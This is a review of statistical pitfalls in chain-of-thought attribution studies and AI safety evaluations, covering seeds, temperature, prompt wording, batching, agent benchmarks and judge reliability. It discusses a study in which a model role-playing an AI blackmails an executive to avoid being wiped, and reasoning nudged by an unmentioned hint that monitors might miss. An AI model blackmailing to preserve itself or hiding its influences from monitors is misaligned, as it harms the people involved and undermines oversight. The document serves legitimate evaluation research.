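Earlier studies interrupted the chain and forced the model to answer immediately, which can miss important sentences. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning at first points to the wrong answer, 20. In the thirteenth sentence, it proposes converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. Continuations that include this sentence are much more accurate than those that start before it. Forcing an answer right after the sentence doesn't reveal the improvement, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

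### Content that comes back

Replacing one sentence may have little effect because the model makes the same point later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could recover the right answer from the other steps even after losing a single important one.

Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to intervene before the content stops reappearing, and call this number *resilience*. They regenerate the chain from $S_i$ and search all the new text for the sentence most similar to $S_i$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they add one to the count and regenerate from that sentence. They stop when they find no match or reach a maximum number of attempts. Because the search covers everything after the cut, early sentences have more chances of a match than late ones, whatever their content.

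A stricter measure, *importance++*, uses only continuations in which the content never reappears:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\, T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

### Does self-preservation drive blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from research at Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's emails. It learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their chains of thought often mention survival.

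The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models at temperature 0.7. For each model, they generated 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and do not claim that it rules out self-preservation as an influence inside the model, since a model could act on a goal without writing it down.

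A second experiment supports the conclusion. Inserting self-preservation sentences at various points in the chain of thought barely changed the blackmail rate, whether the researchers wrote the sentences or the model generated them.

All the chains responded to the same scenario, so more chains or continuations would make the estimates more precise only for that scenario. The role of written reasoning can differ greatly between tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a chain, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Numerical errors carried through 16 times as often on a hard set of arithmetic problems as on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Across 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the type of corruption for 0.8%.

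### How small an effect 100 continuations can detect

When the blackmail rate is near 50% and each side has 100 continuations, the 95% margin for the difference between the two rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points either way. The similarity filter makes it wider. If 50 of the 100 regenerated continuations remain, the margin is 17 points, and if ten remain, it is about 33. Bogdan and colleagues warn that importance estimates can have high variance when fewer than about ten remain.

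At rates near 50%, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. Measuring the effect of a single sentence to within three percentage points would take about 2,100 continuations in each condition.

KL divergence has the further problem of upward bias. Even if a sentence has no effect, two sets of continuations will rarely contain exactly the same mix of outcomes, and the divergence turns any mismatch into a positive number. With $k$ reasonably common outcomes and $n$ and $m$ continuations, its average value when there is no effect is approximately

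$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 100 continuations on each side, this error is 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.05 for six. Averaging over many sentences does not reduce it, because the error is always in the same direction. Macar and colleagues found that the basic importance measure was about the same for every type of sentence, as we would also expect if noise dominated the measure.

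The reported values of 0.001 to 0.003 are below this noise level, so they are unlikely to be simple averages of divergences between raw counts with several common outcomes. The researchers may have pooled the counts from many sentences before comparing them, which would reduce the bias but let sentences that encourage blackmail cancel out sentences that discourage it. Or nearly all continuations may have ended the same way, which would make the divergence small for any sentence at that point in the chain. The paper and its appendices mention no smoothing, bias correction or confidence interval for these values, so readers can't tell whether they differ from zero. The values are consistent with a negligible effect, but they don't establish an upper limit on its size.

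The researchers' code is public, so others could recompute the results as changes in the blackmail rate, which have a direction and are easier to interpret. Bootstrapping whole chains would give an interval that accounts for differences between chains. Anyone who prefers KL divergence could measure the noise level directly by comparing two batches of continuations that both keep the sentence.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, used a similar control when measuring the effect of single tokens on maths answers. Between two batches with identical prompts and random seeds, rounding differences changed whether the estimated effect was positive, negative or zero in 9–23% of cases. Feeding the partial chain back to the model as a new prompt, as most studies do, raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. The errors were about as often positive as negative, so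 averages over many tokens were largely unaffected. Lists of the most important tokens were much less reliable. In the main experiment, the list from re-fed prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.68 with the original, compared with 0.84 for an exact repeat.

A researcher who tests every sentence in a chain also needs to allow for the number of tests. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, score whether each step follows from earlier ones, which is a different question from what caused the answer. But their sample-size formula applies to any rate estimated at $m$ points in a chain. To keep all $m$ errors below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

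$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples at each point. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied had 144 sentences on average. Estimating the outcome rate after every sentence to within ten points, with 95% confidence for the whole chain, would take 433 continuations per sentence. With 100, the formula guarantees only 21 points, though it is conservative.

Many chains with few continuations each give a more efficient estimate of an average effect, just as many prompts are better than many answers per prompt. In the résumé study, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of eight résumés, sampled one continuation from each sentence and grouped similar sentences together. The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 points for one résumé and 6.2 for another. The filler phrase "Okay, let's see" had an estimated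 effect of −1.6 points for one résumé and +2.0 for another. It is hard to see why it would help one candidate and hurt another, so effects of one or two points in this study are probably noise.

### What the similarity filter selects

The filter in the basic importance measure keeps the causal comparison valid because it depends only on the first new sentence. The model draws that sentence from the same preceding text each time, so no hidden difference between the chains can affect both the sentence and the outcome. However, the measure compares $S_i$ with the model's own alternatives. If most alternatives to a blackmail plan are other blackmail plans, the plan will have low importance even if the model would never blackmail anyone without planning to.

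The definition of "similar" also affects the result. Macar and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity, so about half of the comparisons count as dissimilar in any dataset. If the model nearly always repeats itself, that half would include many near-copies.

Importance++ is harder to interpret because it selects continuations by what the model writes later. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail whether or not the model keeps a planning sentence. Of those 60, 54 state the plan again, while only four of the other 40 do. Discarding every continuation that states the plan leaves six with blackmail and 36 without, a rate of 14%. Comparing this with the original 60% gives a divergence of 0.45, even though replacing the sentence did not change the blackmail rate. The plan might be a necessary step towards blackmail, or it might only be a sign that the earlier text had already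 made blackmail likely.

The resilience procedure avoids part of this problem by regenerating the chain from the point where the plan reappears instead of discarding the chain, so chains heading for blackmail stay in the sample. But if the researchers drop chains that still contain the plan after the maximum number of attempts, the sample is again selected against blackmail. Macar and colleagues do not report how many chains reached that limit.

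Persistent content can also leave fewer usable continuations, which increases the upward bias. With two outcomes, noise alone gives an expected value of 0.01 when 100 continuations remain on each side and 0.055 when one side drops to ten. Planning sentences were more resilient than self-preservation sentences, so part of their higher importance could come from this bias. Reporting the number of remaining continuations for each sentence type would show how large that part might be.

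### Handwritten and regenerated sentences

Researchers can also insert a sentence instead of removing one, and see whether what follows changes. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into chains of thought about blackmail and whistleblowing. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from a different chain by the same model. They *regenerated* a further group by sampling many possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and keeping those with the intended meaning.

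The first three kinds had near-zero effects on the final decision, while regenerated sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. Macar and colleagues suggest that models ignore or correct text that doesn't fit their own reasoning. If so, a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the written reasoning doesn't matter.

The difference is much less clear in the text just after the insertion, and it partly reverses in maths problems:

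| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Regenerated | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The regenerated sentences may also have had an advantage because of where they appeared. At points where the model is already very likely to choose blackmail, it may never produce a sentence expressing doubt, so those points would supply no regenerated sentences. A fair comparison would test handwritten sentences only at points where the model also produced a suitable one.

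von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to the chains of nine models, such as adding a wrong step or replacing a step with text from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. However, the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they counted a model as robust if at least five of eight continuations were correct. That rule hides moderate damage. If a change cut the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 80%, the share of robust cases would fall only from almost 100% to 94%.

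Paraphrasing the chain so far, which should have been harmless, caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models then continued in the same confident style. After a paraphrase, 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unaltered chains. An edit can therefore change the outcome through its style as well as its content. Regenerating sentences reduces this problem because the model writes them in its own style.

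### When the answer settles

A sentence can have little importance because the answer no longer depends on what the model writes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every step in the chain of thought. They found that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the chain ends. The steps after that switch do not change the probability of the final answer.

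*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer at a certain point from whether the answer stays right at every later point tested. *Settle* (2026) applies the second test to sets of 500 maths chains. In 84–88% of the chains, the model reached a correct answer early, typically 19–32% of the way through, and kept it. When the researchers sampled a second set from one of the models, the share changed only from 87.8% to 86.6%.

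Neither test detects a model that settles early on a wrong answer, and a decision about blackmail has no reference answer to check against. The measure in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) suits such cases better because it tracks when the model's preference for its own eventual answer becomes stable, whether or not that answer is right.

These methods all test which answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning. As the binary-digits example shows, a chain may be heading towards an answer that the model can't give yet. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead let the model finish its reasoning 128 times from each point and recorded how often its answer was right. On competition maths, this success rate rose steadily in only 15–45% of the correct chains, depending on the model. In others it dropped sharply when the model tried an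 approach that did not work. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so small dips may be noise.

Given these results, a sentence's position could explain its low importance in the blackmail study. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences written after the outcome had settled, meaning that more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Macar and colleagues do not mention such a rule for the blackmail chains. If self-preservation sentences tend to come later than planning sentences, their position alone would reduce their effect. Comparing sentences at points with similar blackmail rates would separate the effect of content from that of position.

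### Transplanting a hinted chain

Regeneration can also reveal an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, added the chain's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

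The model gave the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues copied more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A monitor that looks for one false statement could easily miss it.

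However, the rise itself is weak evidence about the hint, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among chains that end in the correct answer, the average chance of reaching it can only stay level or rise as the chain gets longer. The same argument applies to any answer. Let $V_t$ be the chance of reaching answer X from the first $t$ sentences, and let $p$ be the chance at the start. Among chains that end in X, the average of $V_t$ is

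$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[V_t^2]}{p} = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}{p}$$

The variance starts at zero and grows as chains move towards different answers, so the average climbs from $p$ to 1 even without a hint. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the transplant experiment, where the model wrote the chain with the hint and continued it without, but the selection also pushes the average up there. A control would transplant chains that reached the same wrong answers without a hint. If their curves rose just as gradually, the gradual rise would be a general feature of reasoning towards an answer and not a mark of the hint. Macar and colleagues do not report this comparison.

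## Behaviour scores: seeds, temperature, prompt wording and serving hardware

Most safety scores come from a judge labelling a model's answers to a list of dangerous requests. Running the same test again can change the score, and so can changing the temperature, prompt wording or serving software, which evaluators often treat as details.

### Seeds and temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label.

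A change from a refusal to a partial answer with warnings counts as a flip, so the figure overstates how often a safe answer became a dangerous one. The most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. One of these received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Prompts with obvious danger words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than the rest.

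The flip rate also depends on how many answers the evaluator collects. If every answer had a 1% chance of an unusual label, about 18% of prompts would flip over 20 answers but only about 5% over five. Flip rates are therefore not comparable between studies that collect different numbers of answers per prompt, but failure probabilities are.

Larsen reports that 9.5% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1, but these percentages probably leave out some prompts that flipped. At temperature 0, a prompt's most common label covered 95.1% of its five answers on average. If only 9.5% of prompts had flipped, that label would have covered less than half of their answers on average, so most of them would have split two-two-one among the three labels. The percentages more likely count only the prompts that the paper elsewhere calls unstable, where fewer than four of the five answers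 agreed.

Flips were more common at temperature 1, but the rate of full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 in models they had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). The higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. An evaluator therefore can't adjust a score measured at one temperature to predict the score at another.

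Raising the temperature can change a refusal within its first few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, far above normal settings, 43% of the answers to prompts refused under greedy decoding diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a recognisable refusal. The models rarely gave harmful answers at temperature 2 to prompts they had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding.

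Larger models may be more consistent. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. At temperature 0.3, three general-purpose models of about 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53–79% of questions, compared with 96–99% for three models of roughly 50 to 70 billion. These were knowledge questions, so the result doesn't establish that larger models also refuse more consistently, but it is a reason not to apply Larsen's 18–28% to larger models.

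### What three answers per prompt can show

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt "for 95% reliability". This percentage is the share of prompts for which the most common label among three answers, drawn at random from 20, matched the most common label among all 20. The share was 92.4% with one answer, 95.0% with three and 97.8% with ten.

Testing whether three answers reveal a model's usual behaviour does not show whether the model ever fails. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of producing no failures in three answers. If the most common label decides the result, a single failure is outvoted, and the chance that the prompt counts as safe rises to 97%. Even with all 20 answers, the most common label would usually be "refusal" for a prompt that fails 40% of the time.

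An evaluator needs 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a prompt that fails 10% of the time. If the prompt fails 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299. Failures that appear only once in thousands of answers need other methods.

However, even one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts. Some prompts will look safer than they are and others more dangerous, but these errors cancel on average. Larsen's finding that a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts therefore doesn't mean the overall rate is wrong by 7.6 percentage points.

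### Failure probabilities under repeated use

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) estimated failure probabilities directly. The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

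Broadwater concludes that testing with few answers hides differences between models. But collecting more answers to the same prompts makes an average more precise without shifting it in either direction. The conventional test gave 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that failed to refuse explicitly and nothing for a harmful or incoherent one. Scored this way, the labels from the 100-answer test give about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. With 270 independent answers, chance would rarely move either score by more than about 0.03. Something other than the number of answers must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the judge scored the answers.

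Broadwater also found that fewer prompts were free of failures with 100 answers each than with three. This would be true of any model whose answers vary. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of no failures in three answers and a 13% chance of none in 100.

The definition of failure had a large effect:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
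| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often under all three definitions, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the size of the gap is not. Most of Gemma's failures were answers without an explicit refusal. The judge's instructions put even a safe and ethical answer in this category if it did not clearly decline the request.

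Temperature had less effect than the definition. As temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rates of Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%.

Broadwater converts the failure rates into expected incidents, such as 19,504 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This figure would apply to a service only if every query were one of these 90 prompts or another that fails equally often. A company would first have to estimate what share of its traffic consists of such prompts.

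### Wording as a random draw or a fixed choice

Rewording an instruction can change a score much more than changing the seed. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on exam and maths questions, using ten wordings of the instructions and, separately, five seeds at temperature 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points between wordings, depending on the model.

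Changing the seed barely affected most models' accuracy, although many individual answers changed. Llama-3.1 8B gave the same answer under all five seeds on 37.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions, yet its accuracy varied by only 2.3 points. A new seed helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the changes mostly cancel over a large set, whereas the general effect of a new instruction applies to every question and does not cancel.

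Those 15.2 points exclude one wording that sharply lowered every model's accuracy on the multiple-choice sets. It required models to reply "with only a single letter", which probably stopped them from reasoning before they answered. If so, the task was different, and leaving that wording out was reasonable. But dropping wordings after seeing the results can make a model look more stable than it is, so it is better to decide beforehand which wordings are equivalent.

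Whether to treat wording as random depends on how people will use the model. If a company's tool always sends the same instructions, only the result under those instructions matters. If users write their own requests, the evaluator should sample wordings and average over them. Wordings from real conversations are better than invented ones because they reflect how people actually write.

The number of wordings limits the precision of such an average. Nine draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations, so a range of 10 points across nine wordings suggests a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A test with one randomly chosen wording would have at least this much uncertainty, however many questions it used. Averaging over nine wordings would reduce the uncertainty from wording to about 1.1 points.

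Users who want a harmful answer can keep rewording a request until one version works. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model fails under the most effective wording they are likely to try, rather than the average failure rate across wordings.

Some summary measures hide the effects of prompt wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that solves half the tasks under one wording and the other half under another gets a perfect score, even though the outcome of every task changes. Reporting the share of tasks whose outcome changes would make this visible.

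Scores also depend on text that users never see, because chat models receive each message inside a template of markers and standard instructions. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable combinations of template, numerical precision and rules for filtering tokens. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without the system message. These settings are fixed choices, so an evaluator should copy them from the deployed system.

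The choice of questions can change a score more than any of these. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of questions but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The paper suggests that the first set included questions chosen because they produced the effect.

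### Why temperature zero is not fully deterministic

Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same answer, the token scores can differ slightly between runs. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

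Servers process requests from several users in *batches*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the results very slightly, usually with no effect on the output. But if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards may change. People who use a model over the internet can't control which requests share a batch with theirs.

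*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how often safety results change when a server batches requests differently. In tests of three small models at temperature 0, changing the batching changed 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on general knowledge and reasoning questions. The difference suggested that refusals were especially sensitive to batching.

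Most of these flips were labelling errors. Kadadekar read 63 of them and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In some of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the automatic scorer had misread one refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the rate for the other questions. One person did all the checking, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a test of 15 models also found no general tendency for safety labels to flip more often.

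In that larger test, the share of safety labels that flipped ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Models whose text changed more often with batching also had more safety flips (correlation 0.91). An automatic scorer produced these labels too, so some of the flips may again be refusals in different words.

The predominant direction of the flips differed between experiments. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In another experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards compliance. That experiment found no effect on the overall rate, but it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more.

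To test the cause, Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped before and ran them again on the same type of hardware. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 of the 55 labels flipped. With a setting that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, no labels flipped and no answers changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused these flips. The test covered three models with at most 3 billion parameters on one type of chip.

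Batch-invariant computation lets a second laboratory with the same software and hardware reproduce a test result, but it does not reduce the variation between seeds at ordinary sampling temperatures.

Larsen found instability at temperature 0 in a much larger share of prompts, which batching alone may not explain. That study used larger models, five runs per prompt and a separate label for partial answers, all of which create more chances for a flip. Its judge may also have given different labels to answers with the same content. Reading a sample of the flipped pairs, as Kadadekar did, would show how many flips reflected real differences between the answers.

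### Agents and long tasks

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in two agent programs and repeated the whole benchmark ten times with each setup. The best and worst of the ten pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Pass rates still varied at temperature 0.

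Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

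Early differences between runs can decide the outcome of a long task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third.

Long tasks can move a benchmark's overall pass rate only so far, however. If the runs on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a pass rate $\bar p$ over $N$ tasks from one run of the benchmark to the next is at most

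$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}}$$

For an agent with a pass rate of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can be at most 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points for such an agent, which implies that about half of the total variance came from differences between runs of the same task. Longer tasks might raise the standard deviation towards that limit. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points, however consistent the agent is.

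Results for individual tasks varied much more. The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. With a 34.4% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. If it had always solved the same tasks, both figures would have been 34.4%. For a safety rule, such as never deleting files without permission, the share of tasks on which the agent obeys the rule every time usually matters more than the average.

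Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting consistency as an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions:

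$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-question variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the within-question variance. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, which tests AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level, and they conclude that GPT-5 is more reliable as well as more capable.

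The ICC does not measure consistency alone, because it also rises when the questions differ more in difficulty for the model. Their figures make it possible to calculate how often two runs on the same question disagree, which is $2\sigma_w^2$:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o runs disagree | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
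| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o, but its runs disagree twice as often. GPT-4o is more consistent there because it nearly always fails. The ICC is therefore a poor measure of how predictable an agent is, but it is still useful for planning, since a low value means that repeated runs add a lot of information about the average.

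The ICC estimates also fell with more runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for difficult tasks, partly for this reason. Most of the fall comes from their formula for $\sigma_b^2$, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores. With few runs, these averages contain a lot of within-question noise, and the formula counts it as differences between questions. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of runs from this variance would correct most of the error without extra runs.

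Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that depends only on variation between runs of the same task. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task $t$, its *outcome consistency* is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. On GAIA's third level, it would be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5. An agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, so the measure is only informative alongside the pass rate.

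Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models and two benchmarks. They leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### Fine-tuning seeds

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. The random seed affects things like the order of the training examples, so two models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds can have different failure rates.

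Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five training seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

Resampling the answers is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 440 prompts and a compliance rate near 78%, sampling the answers gives a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so five scores would span at most about 4.7 points on average. The gap is somewhat less surprising because it is the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues examined. Fine-tuning raised the compliance rate substantially in every combination, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the seed.

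Seeds matter less when the effect is large. *DACE* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, repeated its training with three seeds on one model. Its main safety differences from an earlier method were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds. The paper treats the smaller differences, in how well the models followed harmless requests, as noise. However, three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

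Retraining is expensive, so some researchers resample answers from a single trained model instead. *SHARD* (2026) did this five times for each of 50 prompts, but acknowledges that resampling does not replace retraining with several seeds. As with attributions, testing one trained model is enough to support a claim about that model, but not a claim that a training method makes models safer.

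## Judges: how errors in labelling answers widen or shift the interval

A failure rate based on a judge's labels measures how often the judge labels answers as harmful, which may differ from how often the model fails. If the judge gives the same answer different labels on different runs, it adds noise, which repeated runs can reduce. If it always gives the same wrong label, for example by flagging every answer that mentions a weapon, it shifts the failure rate, and collecting more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

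### Running the judge again

Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its evaluation code, called aisev. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that aisev runs its judge without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applies. Over 20 identical runs, pass/fail verdicts on items near the decision boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. In a test with 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even when Tamba forced the judge to pick the most likely token at every step.

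These rates describe borderline items, so they don't measure how much the score of a whole test varies. If 20 of 1,000 answers are borderline and the judge flags each of them half the time, its inconsistency gives the failure rate a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. That hardly matters for a failure rate of 10%, but it does for one of 0.5%.

Judges seem less consistent when comparing two similar answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two good answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of this variation may come from a preference for whichever answer comes first. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

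Averaging repeated scores works well when the scores are numerical. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The average of five scores ranked the answers equally well at both temperatures, though the answers came from only three widely spaced levels of sycophancy.

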